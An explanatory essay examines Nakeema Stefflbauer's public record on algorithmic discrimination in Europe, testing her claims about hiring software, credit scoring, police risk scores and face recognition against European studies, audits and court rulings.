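# Nakeema Stefflbauer on algorithmic discrimination against racialized people in Europe

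## Who is Nakeema Stefflbauer, and what is the public record?

Nakeema Stefflbauer is an American software executive in Berlin and the founder of FrauenLoop, a non-profit that trains resident, migrant and refugee women for technology jobs. Since at least 2019 she has also written and spoken about automated decision systems, which is software that makes decisions about people or produces the scores or rankings on which those decisions rest. She generally argues that no such system is free of human bias, because it repeats the patterns in old records and the blind spots of its makers. Few of the makers are women, migrants or racialized people (people whom a society assigns to a race or ethnic group and disadvantages for it), and the data often represent these groups poorly, so the software makes more errors about them. Companies and public bodies in Europe nevertheless use it in hiring, education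 and public safety, with too little checking.

She has made most of this case aloud, at conferences and on podcasts, and comparatively little of it in print.

### Software work, FrauenLoop and Techincolor.eu

Stefflbauer came to algorithmic discrimination through delivering software rather than through academic research on the subject. Her Harvard doctorate is in modern Middle East history, according to the page for *Gender, race, and the German tech divide*, a podcast episode from the business school ESMT Berlin. She has spent her career in digital transformation, moving organisations' operations onto new software. The biography accompanying her conference keynote *Dodging AI Dystopia* (Stefflbauer, 2022) lists projects in the United States, Canada and Germany in online learning, online retail, financial and insurance technology, and enterprise resource planning (the systems that run a firm's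 accounts, stock and staffing). By 2023 she was a division director at ERGO Technology & Services, a technology company of the German insurer ERGO.

She also invests in start-ups. A later conference profile, re:publica's *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, describes her as an active angel investor (a private individual who funds early-stage companies) for the venture capital firm Atomico, backing "tech- and AI-driven software companies in Europe". Knowledge4Innovation's *Nakeema Stefflbauer* also lists a fellowship at Included.VC, a venture capital programme.

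So Stefflbauer also builds and finances the kind of product she criticises, which gives her first-hand knowledge of how software projects choose their data, testers and deadlines. This differs from what an auditor learns by feeding matched cases into a working system and comparing the results. None of her known works is an audit or a statistical study.

Stefflbauer founded FrauenLoop in 2016, when she had worked in Berlin's technology sector for about two years. In an undated video interview with Projekt Zukunft, *Dr. Nakeema Stefflbauer, founder and CEO of FrauenLoop*, she recalled leaving a mixed neighbourhood each morning for a "bubble" of mostly white men under 35. Kpakima (2023) reported in *Meet The Woman Making German Tech More Inclusive* that she found the first students by visiting refugee hostels. In the same profile, she complained that the leaders of an earlier training effort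 wanted refugees in their photographs and did not care about the gender imbalance.

The programme is a 12-month evening course with weekend workshops. It began with web development and later added data analysis, software testing, machine learning and an introduction to neural networks. The mentors are women who work in technical jobs, and they also coach students on CVs and technical interviews. FrauenLoop subsidises refugees and asylum seekers and asks everyone else for a donation, according to the World Economic Forum's *This German non-profit is helping women break into the tech industry* (2021).

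FrauenLoop's results are harder to establish. In 2021 Stefflbauer put the share of graduates who had found employment at about 40%. Two years later, Kpakima reported 10 to 15 full-time technology job offers a year for every 50 women who choose to complete the course, or 20 to 30%. The two figures need not conflict, since the first counts graduates to date in any employment and the second counts full-time technology offers within a year. In ERGO's *In tech, there are no stupid questions* (2023), Stefflbauer also reported an average salary rise of 86% among graduates. All of these figures come from Stefflbauer or FrauenLoop, and none comes with a comparison group of similar women who did not take the course, so it is unclear how much of these outcomes the training caused.

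Techincolor.eu, also called Tech In Color, is a network of senior technology professionals in Europe from diverse ethnic and racial backgrounds. It aims to get them more visibility and opportunities. Both organisations follow from the thesis that software fails people partly because nobody like them helped to make it. If that is right, bringing those people into teams and senior posts would help fix the software as well as give them jobs.

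### The terms

The clearest examples of automated decision systems are in government. In *re:publica 2019* (2019), its programme notes for a Berlin conference, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch listed software that EU governments use to detect welfare fraud, identify children who may be in danger of neglect, and determine how much care elderly or disabled people should receive. The definition covers these systems even when an official signs the letter or makes the visit, because the official's choice is based on the software's score.

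"Racialized" refers to how a society treats people. A woman born in Berlin, with a German passport and Turkish grandparents, is racialized if employers treat her as a Turk and pass her over for it. Migration status is a person's legal position as a citizen, resident foreigner, asylum seeker or refugee, and she is a citizen. A white Canadian on a Berlin work permit is legally a foreigner, but few employers would racialize that person. Stefflbauer's work concerns people in both situations, and a system can disadvantage someone through racialization or migration status without doing so through the other.

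A proxy is a recorded detail that stands in for a trait the system is not given. For example, a firm might remove names, photographs and nationalities from job applications before its software ranks them. An application may still list a secondary school in Damascus, and software that has learned to rank German schools higher will sort applicants by origin even though the applications have no field for it.

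EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on a protected ground such as sex. For example, a program would discriminate directly if it deducted points from an application because the applicant is Black. Kelly-Lyth (2025) sets out the statutory wording in *Algorithmic discrimination*, from a training course on litigation. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can justify it by a legitimate aim and by appropriate and necessary means. Neither form requires intent to discriminate.

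Figures from the French social security system show how a proxy can produce an indirect effect. Xenidis, in *Algorithmic governance in Europe*, reports that the system scores benefit recipients for risk on 41 factors, one of which is being a single-parent family. These families make up 16% of recipients and 36% of on-site checks, so they are roughly three times as likely as other recipients to get a visit (36/16 against 64/84). About 95% of the single parents are mothers, so the factor mostly affects women even though it doesn't mention sex. Whether this is indirect discrimination in law depends on the justification, which can't be judged from the percentages alone.

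Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for a protected group, produced by or through an automated decision system. Some writers, such as Karagianni in *Algorithms aren't neutral*, use the term more broadly for automated systems whose outcomes systematically disadvantage particular groups, without a separate test of whether the disadvantage is justified. The difference matters for reading Stefflbauer because she writes as a technologist and does not sort her cases into legal categories. Some of what she describes would be discrimination in Karagianni's sense, but a court might find it lawful or never consider it.

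### Talks, interviews and writings by date

The known items vary a great deal in how much of them survives.

- May 2019: a talk at re:publica, the Berlin conference on digital society, which opened on 6 May. The conference's speaker page, re:publica's *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, is a biography. No session title, abstract or recording has turned up.
- 21 July 2019: an essay on AI hype, which Stefflbauer first posted on the technology site HackerNoon under the name docstefflbauer (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Hype Keeps Us Stuck in “The Good Old Days”*. The Gunda Werner Institute, which belongs to Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, republished it on 25 October. The full text survives.
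- 27 March 2020: Stefflbauer and Yazdani (2020), in *Future Tense*, a piece with the artist Nushin Yazdani on the digital stage of a Berlin theatre, Hebbel am Ufer. Its full title is "Future Tense: AI From the Margins". The usual date for the video is 2021, probably because of the Detroit exhibition that autumn which Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Nakeema Damali Stefflbauer* mentions. An abstract survives.
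- By September 2020: a panel at the European Parliament under the title "Automated Discrimination?". The programme, Greens/EFA's *Automated Discrimination*, names Stefflbauer among the speakers, and no transcript has turned up. The latest possible date comes from Humanity in Action's *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, a biography of that month which already lists the appearance, along with a talk at the Böll Foundation of which only this mention remains.
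- 2 March 2021: episode 10 of Campus 10178, the ESMT Berlin podcast. A recording and a summary survive.
- April 2021: a Heinrich Böll Foundation report. Its text has not turned up, and the author profile on the foundation's migration portal, Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, is only a biography. The report therefore cannot count as evidence of her views.
- June 2021: a Thomson Reuters Foundation interview on job applications and hiring software. The full text survives on the World Economic Forum's site.
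- 13 July 2022: the keynote "Dodging AI Dystopia: you can't save the world alone" at EuroPython, a conference for users of the Python programming language. An abstract and a video recording survive, without a transcript.
- February 2023: Kpakima's profile. The full text survives. It concerns FrauenLoop and the make-up of the German technology industry, not algorithms.
- 25 May 2023: the ERGO interview, ahead of a re:publica session on 6 June. The text of the interview survives, and the subject of both is women's financial independence.
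- January 2024: a German development ministry report on feminist development policy and digital transformation, BMZ (2024), with Stefflbauer's name in a list of people. This is a mention only.

A few items are undated. The Projekt Zukunft interview is available as video and text. In it, Stefflbauer recalls being invited to a European parliamentary panel to present FrauenLoop as a model of good practice, though it is unclear whether this was the "Automated Discrimination?" event. She discusses her career and the industry's future in *#22* of the recruitment podcast Talent Talks with Nawres, which is available as a recording and summary. The only record of her keynote for Humanity in Action in Amsterdam is a line in the Silbersalz biography.

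No full essay by Stefflbauer on race and algorithms in Europe has turned up. *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, her entry in the Speakerinnen directory of women speakers, lists talks on "algorithms and hiring bias" and "outsmarting discriminating algorithms". It links to her personal site, nakeema.net, and to a FrauenLoop blog, but no essay from either has turned up. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Gunda Werner Institute's index of its articles on the subject, lists nothing by her except the 2019 essay. Later writing may well exist, but the last dated item about algorithms is the 2022 keynote.

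That leaves the 2019 essay as the fullest written statement of the thesis. It opens with romance novels. Stefflbauer writes that once women could become surgeons and pilots themselves, men in those jobs lost their mystery as romantic heroes, and publishers brought in vampires and werewolves. She thinks the technology industry similarly promoted a new hero, AI, after women inside the industry began to report how it worked. AI was supposedly driven by data alone and free from human error, but she argues that there is "no such thing as bias-free, human-independent technology".

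Part of her evidence is her own experience with a major credit card issuer that had promised her a pre-approved credit line. She sent a scan of her driving licence, a passport photograph and a selfie, and the company replied that she "could not be verified". Its representatives could not explain what the software had done, and there was no other way to apply. One failed check can't establish that skin colour was the cause, and she does not say that it was. It better supports her procedural complaint that a firm had handed a decision to software its own staff could neither explain nor correct.

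She calls for teaching people how the technology works, diversifying it, and demanding to know what data a system was trained on before it is used to judge anyone. She also wants a process for catching errors and guidelines on ethics, privacy and fair use. The essay conflates two causes of bias, unrepresentative data and unrepresentative developers. A diverse team that trains its software on ten years of one-sided hiring records will still get one-sided rankings unless someone thinks to check for them. FrauenLoop is based on Stefflbauer's belief that people hurt by such rankings are more likely to check.

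The essay does not place any of its cases in Europe. The cases it names are Amazon's hiring tool and the iPhone X's face unlocking in China. Its passage on police face recognition identifies no force or country, and Stefflbauer does not say where the card issuer was. The abstract of the 2022 keynote refers to algorithms in "EU education, employment, and public safety systems", without naming one. Among the works with a full text, only the June 2021 interview ties her argument about algorithms to a particular European setting, the German job application.

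## How can hiring software shut out migrant women and women of colour?

In the June 2021 interview, Stefflbauer argued that applicant screening software (software that filters, scores or ranks job applications before a recruiter reads them) can reject a qualified woman because of the wording of her CV. According to the World Economic Forum text of the interview, she may not know that her CV needs "a certain concentration of keywords", or she may include a detail that counts against her, such as a foreign school, the word "married" or maternity leave. In either case, nobody reads her application, so she keeps applying without learning why she isn't invited to interviews.

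In the interview, Stefflbauer names no hiring software or employer that uses it, and she gives no count of rejected applicants. She describes, as a practitioner, what such software can do. The summary of her podcast with ESMT Berlin three months earlier doesn't mention hiring software.

### What a German CV contains

German CVs usually state age, nationality and marital status, which applicants in other countries rarely list. Hiring software can therefore read these traits directly instead of inferring them from proxies. An employer who wanted to keep these traits out of the scoring would have to remove them first, and the proxies would remain.

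*Gender and tech education*, an undated Heinrich Böll Foundation report on a 2019 study, gives FrauenLoop's findings on where migrant women learn this CV format. It is probably the foundation's April 2021 report. According to the report, government-sponsored German courses teach 100% of immigrant and refugee women the format, which includes marital status, religion and secondary school, and for many of them the language class is the only source of advice on CVs. The report doesn't explain how FrauenLoop measured the 100% figure. It also doesn't name Stefflbauer, so it is better evidence of FrauenLoop's position than of her own.

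Mothers must also decide whether to mention *Elternzeit*, or parental leave, on their CVs. An employer may hold it against them, but leaving it out creates a visible gap in the dates.

### How three kinds of software treat a career break

Before the software can score a CV, it has to turn the file into text and sort the text into fields such as employer, degree and dates. This step can exclude people. In *Automatically rejected?*, an explainer for AlgorithmWatch, Daviet describes an experiment in which qualified applicants failed solely because of how they had formatted their CVs. After this step, the effect of a career break depends on the type of software.

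A keyword filter passes applications that contain all, or enough, of the terms on the employer's list. If the list includes "factory operative", a woman who writes "line operator" misses that term even though she did the same work. A career break affects the result only if it has kept newer terms off the CV or if someone has written a rule that catches it, such as one requiring three years' experience within the last five. The word "married" affects the result only if someone has put it on a list of words to exclude.

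Other software ranks applicants by their similarity to people the firm has already hired. In a simple version, the program lists the details in each CV and counts how many an applicant shares with a typical past hire. It then divides that count by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths, so that applicants don't score higher just for listing more. Suppose the typical hire's details are Python, SQL (a database language) and a German degree. The following scores are invented.

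| Applicant's CV | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Python, SQL, German degree | 3/√(3×3) | 1.00 |
| The same, plus parental leave | 3/√(4×3) | 0.87 |
| Python, SQL, foreign degree | 2/√(3×3) | 0.67 |
| Python, SQL, foreign degree, parental leave | 2/√(4×3) | 0.58 |

Here the break lowers the score because past hires' CVs don't mention one. Mentioning a chess club would lower it just as much. This can happen even if nobody dislikes mothers, and the program has no information on whether people who took leave did the job well. A migrant mother loses points twice. Commercial products use more detailed descriptions of a CV, but any product that rewards resemblance to past hires can have the same problem.

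A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, in this case past applicants marked as hired or rejected. It weights each detail about an applicant by how well that detail separates the two groups. Stefflbauer said in the interview that if none of a company's successful technical hires had ever taken maternity leave, the algorithm would treat leave as disqualifying. Her description fits similarity ranking well, but it leaves out the rejected applicants, whose records a classifier also learns from.

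A classifier trained on a firm's past hiring decisions learns to mark down career breaks only if the data link them with rejection. The link can be indirect, for example through a shortage of recent projects. Suppose a firm had 1,000 applicants and hired 100, none of whom had taken a break. If none of the 900 rejected applicants had taken one either, an ordinary classifier would have no reason to penalise breaks. If 50 of the rejected applicants had taken one, the firm would have hired 0 of 50 people with breaks and 100 of the other 950, or about 11%. The classifier would then probably learn a penalty, unless other details in the CVs explained the difference. If the firm had instead hired 5 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, both rates would be 10% and there would be no penalty to learn, even though only 5 of the 100 people hired had taken a break.

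Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the standard example of a learned penalty. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that the tool learned from a male-dominated hiring history and marked down CVs containing the word "women". Daviet notes that Amazon says it ended the project before putting the tool into use. The case is therefore evidence that software can learn such a penalty, but it doesn't show that the tool denied any applicant a job.

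### What a pass rate or a single case can prove

In another invented example, two groups of 100 applicants are equally qualified for a job. The software passes 40 people from the first group and 10 from the second, so members of the second group have a quarter of the first group's chance of reaching a recruiter. With groups of this size, luck would produce a gap this large far less than once in ten thousand trials.

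American regulators use a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that this US rule may not suit the EU. A ratio of 0.25 is low by any standard and would justify an investigation. But it doesn't show which rule or detail caused the gap, whether anyone intended it, whether the employer could legally justify the filter, or whether recruiters working alone would have done better. The example also assumes that the groups are equally qualified, which is the hardest part to establish. Outsiders looking at a real firm usually don't know its pass rates or its applicants' qualifications.

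The interview's main case is Gelavizh Ahmadi, a Kurdish Iranian with dual German citizenship and a physics doctorate from the Free University of Berlin. She received a series of rejections when she applied for computing jobs, including some for which she was overqualified. After she removed her Iranian nationality from her CV, more employers replied.

Ahmadi's experience is consistent with discrimination by nationality. But the deleted line was visible to both software and recruiters, so a recruiter who skipped Iranian applicants would have produced the same pattern as a program that scored them down. The article doesn't say whether the employers used screening software, how many applications she sent before and after the change, or whether the jobs were comparable. Ahmadi wondered about racial bias but didn't decide whether it was algorithmic. To find out whether software or recruiters were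 responsible, someone would have to send matched CVs to the same employers at the same time and get the software's scores before any recruiter saw the CVs.

In the Böll report, FrauenLoop wrote about applicants over 35 that automated application platforms make it hard to distinguish between human bias, algorithmic bias and a lack of qualifications.

### What European studies have found

The most relevant European work comes from FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation), an EU-funded project that ran from November 2022 to January 2026. Its members spoke with jobseekers, collected 1,100 anonymised CVs from volunteers, and used real CVs to build artificial ones for testing, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How to Reduce Discrimination when Using Algorithms in Recruitment* (2022). They also wrote software and guidance for employers and developers.

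*Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* (2026), by the European women's rights network WIDE+, describes discussions with 167 people at increased risk of discrimination in seven countries, including Germany. For a Berlin focus group, impactmania (2024) sought women who had applied for jobs online after a career gap or career change, a group close to the one Stefflbauer had in mind. Across the seven countries, many participants reported receiving only automated rejections, often outside working hours, and some had respelled their names to look more Western. These accounts show how applicants adapt to software they can't see, but they are weaker evidence of what the software did, because a recruiter may have made the decision hours before the automated email went out.

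A FINDHR experiment comes closer to testing the claim about keywords and foreign schools. For *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (2025), Fabris, Rus and colleagues asked 142 people in Europe to shortlist fictional candidates, designed to be equally suitable, for ten jobs. Some candidates had European names and careers. Others had non-European names but European schools and employers, like the children of immigrants. A third group, meant to resemble recent migrants, had non-European names, schools and employers, and described their work in less common synonyms.

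Participants shortlisted the European candidates with a probability of 0.17, and candidates who differed only in having a foreign name with a probability of 0.18. The probability for recent migrants was 0.12, which is 29% lower (before rounding) than for the candidates with only a foreign name. A separate group of raters, who saw the CVs without names, schools or employers, also gave the recent migrants slightly lower marks, 3.04 out of 5 against 3.28. Fabris and colleagues attribute this difference in marks to the unusual wording.

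This supports Stefflbauer's choice of details, since a foreign school and the wrong keywords together considerably hurt applicants' chances. But people, not software, chose between the applicants. The result also applies better to migrant women than to women of colour who grew up in Germany, because a foreign name alone did not hurt applicants' chances. I would not rely too heavily on that last finding.

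 The participants were online crowdworkers with no job to fill, and field studies in Germany have repeatedly found discrimination against applicants with Turkish names.

In the same experiment, non-European candidates were 22% less likely to make the shortlist when the ranking favoured European ones. Among participants who chose mostly from the top of the list, the gap was 41%. A biased ranking can therefore disadvantage non-European candidates even if a person makes the final choice.

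Audits of language models, which some employers now use to read CVs, have had less consistent results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gender gap, and the racial preference reversed to favour Black candidates. The audit follows an American method and compares Black and white candidates, so it offers little evidence of how the models would treat a Syrian degree or a Turkish name in Berlin. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* found that newer models had less bias by gender and race but still favoured some educational backgrounds. This is closer to Stefflbauer's example of a foreign school, although favouring prestigious universities is not quite the same as penalising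 foreign ones.

Audits can also mislead. A model that has to pick between two CVs may prefer whichever comes first, and a careless audit would record this as discrimination. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines this problem with 620 CVs and nine models.

One audit, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), does use German text. The researchers paired each of 30 real, anonymous jobseeker profiles with 40 German and Turkish names. They had several small language models write a CV for every pair, then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles such as *Beraterin* (female consultant). A simple classifier could still use slight differences in word choice to tell reliably which CVs the models had written for women. It was much less successful at telling CVs written for Turkish names from those written for German names. The study didn't test hiring decisions,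 but it shows that a woman who asks a chatbot to write her CV may get a text that reveals her gender even after an employer has removed her name, and screening software could learn to use that signal.

### Would recruiters do better?

The main objection to Stefflbauer's argument is that recruiters also discriminate, and software might do so less. The best evidence comes from Restworld, an Italian job-matching platform for hotels and restaurants. A seminar abstract from LISER (2026), a research institute in Luxembourg, describes more than 250,000 applications made while the platform moved in stages from human to automated shortlisting. Human screeners were significantly less likely to shortlist migrants, even after the researchers accounted for differences between workers and jobs, and the penalty varied widely between screeners. They gave more weight to the CV's presentation and signs of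 a native speaker, while the software gave more to experience, job stability and pre-assessment results. After the platform introduced the software, interviews and hires rose for both natives and migrants.

This is a serious challenge because it concerns real applicants and the stage at which Stefflbauer says the harm occurs. But the abstract gives no effect sizes. The software also expanded the shortlist, so both groups could gain while the gap between them stayed the same. A preference for job stability could also hurt women with career breaks, who aren't discussed separately in the abstract.

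Vendors make the broader claim that software can be fair because it ignores race and gender. Elks (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence help close gender gaps at work?*, reported that a young woman got an interview, and then the job, after technology hid her age and gender from recruiters, who had expected a middle-aged man. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, argue that developers can't simply delete race and gender, because both shape the rest of a person's record and an employer's idea of a good candidate. Their evidence is marketing material from three companies that sell video-interview tools, so it undermines the sales pitch but can't show whether the products treat applicants worse than recruiters do.

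Kaya and Bogers compared how often women and men were selected at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters. Across 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, women were 70% as likely as men to be among the software's top recommendations. They were 81% as likely to be selected by recruiters who searched on their own, and 85% as likely to be selected by recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched further.

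So the software alone did worse than people, and the combination did best. But recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so the vacancies being compared may have differed. The ratios also cover everyone in the CV database rather than equally qualified people, and some of the gap may reflect which jobs were on offer. Within job categories, the recruiters' choices still favoured men in about 85% of cases. The study has no figures on race or migration status.

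### Coaching applicants and changing who builds the software

FrauenLoop's more immediate remedy is to coach applicants. The Böll report also calls for a campaign to change the CV format that German classes teach and to drop photographs and other unnecessary personal details. FINDHR took the same approach in a manual on adapting CVs for screening software, which WIDE+ (2025) published with impactmania.

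Coaching should work best against a keyword filter, because an applicant can replace an unusual job title with the one in the advertisement. It can do much less about a foreign degree or a gap in employment. Applicants rarely know which software an employer uses, so they have to guess. If everyone learns the same keywords, coaching no longer gives anyone an advantage, and the employer's system remains unchanged.

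Roughly 40% of FrauenLoop's graduates had found employment, but they had received technical training as well as coaching, so this figure can't show how well coaching works. The Böll report describes 152 women who applied to FrauenLoop, 53% of them from outside the EU. This shows demand for training among migrant women in Berlin, but people who seek out a training course are not a representative sample of all migrant jobseekers. Only 6% of the applicants had completed a degree in computing, science or a related subject, so a lack of qualifications may explain some of their rejections in technology.

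As a longer-term remedy, Stefflbauer proposes including excluded groups in "the testing, creation and roll-out of software". Otherwise, she said, the software will ignore or even harm them. FINDHR reached a similar position. WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) recommends that policymakers require that equality bodies, civil society and groups that experience discrimination be involved in the design, deployment and evaluation of hiring systems. The EU AI Act classes these systems as high-risk.

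None of these studies compares software from diverse teams with software from homogeneous ones, so the remedy still rests on FrauenLoop's premise that people hurt by such software are more likely to check it. A developer who checks also needs suitable data and the authority to delay a release. Saldivar, Wulf and Castillo (2025) warn in *Data Donation* that hiring systems perform significantly worse for groups underrepresented in their data, and 1,100 volunteers can only partly correct this.

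Privacy measures can also make it harder to test for discrimination. In 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new jobseekers for their gender so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. Kaya and Bogers then had to infer gender from first names to test whether the system favoured men. This worked well, but first names are a poor guide to whether someone is a citizen, a refugee or a foreign resident. An employer that wants to test for discrimination by migration status would have to collect that information, keep it from the people and software making the selection, and persuade applicants that it will do so.

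## Do credit scoring, policing and biometric systems in Europe discriminate?

Outside hiring, Stefflbauer makes broader claims, and fewer of her examples are recorded. In the abstract of her 2022 EuroPython keynote, she writes that so many algorithms now run in EU education, employment and public safety that the dystopian television series *Black Mirror* might be "a blueprint for nefarious actors". She names no country or court case in it, and there is no transcript of the examples she gave on stage.

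Her 2019 conference talk was probably *A Modern Romance* (2019), a half-hour re:publica session on how AI affects "women and minorities in a free society". The programme entry lists no speaker or examples. The attribution is based on the title, which fits the essay she published that July, which begins with romance novels. The Greens/EFA programme dates her European Parliament panel to 12 December 2019 and gives only its topic, bias in systems that public authorities and private firms use.

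The video "Future Tense" has the longest list of examples. While Stefflbauer describes what it is like to live with technology that misreads her, windows open on the screen around her. According to a catalogue description of Stefflbauer and Yazdani's video, they show:

- Google software that labelled people of colour as gorillas
- cameras that asked "Did someone blink?" when East Asian people had their eyes open
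- face detection that failed to find Black faces
- emotion software that rated Black basketball players as angrier than white ones, even when they were smiling
- photographic film that manufacturers had calibrated for fair skin

The gorilla label comes from Google Photos, which applied it to pictures of two Black Americans in 2015. The basketball example matches a 2018 study by the American researcher Lauren Rhue, who ran photographs of professional players through commercial emotion classifiers. These failures are real, but none involves a European authority or lender, and most insulted people rather than denying them loans or leading to police stops.

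She came closer to discussing decisions about people in a lecture announced in Futuress' *Outing and Outsmarting Discriminating Algorithms* (2021). Its abstract mentions office entrances that open for a smile, video "personality assessments" and software that grades voices for trustworthiness, again without naming a product or a place. Stefflbauer doesn't cite any of the European cases below in her surviving texts and abstracts, but they are included here to test her claim.

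Unequal error rates, unequal targeting and unlawful discrimination also need different kinds of evidence. A system has unequal error rates if it is wrong more often about one group, for example if it matches innocent Black women to police photographs more often than innocent white women. It has unequal targeting if it directs more checks, stops or refusals at one group, however accurate it is. A court, tribunal or regulator decides whether there was unlawful discrimination after considering the operator's justification. That finding can rest on one person's case, without group statistics.

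### Credit scores

The clearest European ruling on credit comes from Finland. In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit to buy building materials online. Its software gave him points for his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how often people in each category defaulted. The lender did not look at his income or his own record of paying debts. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers.

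In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that this was direct discrimination on several grounds. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order. The lender defended the practice on statistical grounds, and default rates did differ between the categories, but the tribunal held that lenders have to assess each person's creditworthiness on their own circumstances.

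The automated decision system discriminated unlawfully, using sex and language as inputs rather than hidden proxies for them. The ruling supports Stefflbauer's account of how a score can lead a lender to refuse someone because of their group's history. But the man harmed was a native speaker of the majority language, so the ruling is not evidence that European lenders score racialized people lower.

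A more famous case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, concerned automated decisions rather than discrimination. A bank had refused someone a loan because of their SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA, citing trade secrecy, would explain only in outline how it had calculated the score. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The regulation forbids such decisions unless an exception applies.

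In February 2025 the same court ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It held that people have a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a score. Together these rulings address Stefflbauer's complaint, in her 2019 essay, that a card issuer's staff could not tell her why its software had failed to verify her. Rejected applicants can use the rulings to find out which details counted, which is the first thing they need if they suspect discrimination.

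SCHUFA says it doesn't store nationality. But a recent migrant may have little German credit history, and measuring how this affects scores would require data on migration status.

Car insurance offers better evidence on origin. In 2021 Alessandro Fabris and colleagues published an audit of Italian insurers' prices, using quotes from a comparison website. They changed a driver's birthplace or gender and kept the other details the same. Foreign-born drivers often got higher quotes, and in extreme cases a driver born in Laos would pay €1,000 more than one born in Milan. Because the profiles otherwise matched, differences in driving record or car can't explain the gap. The audit measured unequal treatment by birthplace, which is not the same as race, and no court ruled on the quotes.

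### Police risk scores

In Roermond, a Dutch town with a large outlet shopping centre near the German border, police built a system to catch travelling shoplifters and pickpockets. Cameras read the number plates of passing cars, and software scored each car on details such as its country of registration and route. A high score could lead officers to stop the car. Amnesty International examined the project in 2020 and found that the police had defined the target offence, "mobile banditry", as one committed by people from Eastern Europe, which excluded Dutch shoplifters even before the software scored any cars.

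The police denied ethnic profiling and said they were looking at patterns of behaviour. But a Romanian number plate is a proxy for nationality and, less reliably, for being Roma, rather than a pattern of behaviour. This unequal targeting by design is well documented, though no court has found it unlawful. Biased data don't explain it well, because people wrote the bias into the definition.

More figures are available for London's Gangs Matrix, a list the Metropolitan Police set up after the 2011 riots. Officers entered arrests, convictions and intelligence reports, and a formula turned these into a "harm score" that placed each person in a red, amber or green band. Horwath's *Algorithmen, KI und soziale Diskriminierung* quotes a headline about the police removing a thousand young Black men from the list.

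In October 2017 the list held 3,806 people. According to Amnesty, 78% of them were Black, compared with about 13% of London's residents. A Black Londoner was roughly 24 times as likely to be on the list as other Londoners (78/13 against 22/87). Comparing the list with the city's whole population is crude, because the list was supposed to contain people involved in gang violence. The police argued that such violence most affected young Black men, as both victims and suspects. Amnesty replied that Black people made up only 27% of those whom the police held responsible for serious youth violence. A 2018 review for the Mayor of London also concluded that young Black men were overrepresented on the list relative to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims.

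The information commissioner, who enforces data protection law in Britain, found serious breaches that year. In 2022 the police settled a case brought by the human rights group Liberty and accepted that they had run the list unlawfully, in breach of the right to private life. They did not concede racial discrimination, although the targeting was unequal. They scrapped the list in 2024. It is unclear how much the formula contributed to the unequal targeting, because officers chose whom to enter, and a neutral formula would have left a skewed list just as skewed.

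### Face recognition

Police use face recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, an officer uploads an image of an unknown suspect. The software compares it with millions of custody photographs and returns those that score above a set threshold. In live use, cameras scan passers-by and the software compares their faces with a short watchlist.

The newest British test of retrospective search is the strongest support for Stefflbauer's claim about biometric systems. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software used to search the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The table shows how often, at a low threshold, a search for a person who was not in the database still returned somebody (the false positive rate).

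| Person searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 10,000 such searches, the software would wrongly return a candidate about 4 times for white people and 990 times for Black women. The gap between Black men and Black women is nearly as striking as the gap by race. An audit that broke down results only by race or only by sex would not have shown it.

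The Home Office responded that trained staff check every result before anyone acts on it, and that it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in testing. With such checks, a false match does not automatically lead to an arrest. But *The Guardian* reported that month that police chiefs had already known of the problem in 2024 and had ordered forces to use a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order. The unequal error rates therefore resulted partly from the threshold the chiefs chose, knowing roughly what harm it would do and to whom.

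Live face recognition has a better record. In 2023 the laboratory tested the software used in London and South Wales and found no statistically significant difference by race or sex at the threshold the police normally used, though Black people got more false alerts at lower thresholds. In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people.

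The police called this imbalance statistically insignificant, but that depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times. If the share was closer to the 13% in London as a whole, that would almost never happen. A watchlist with many Black suspects would also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, because people are more often confused with others of the same sex and ethnic group. Ten cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

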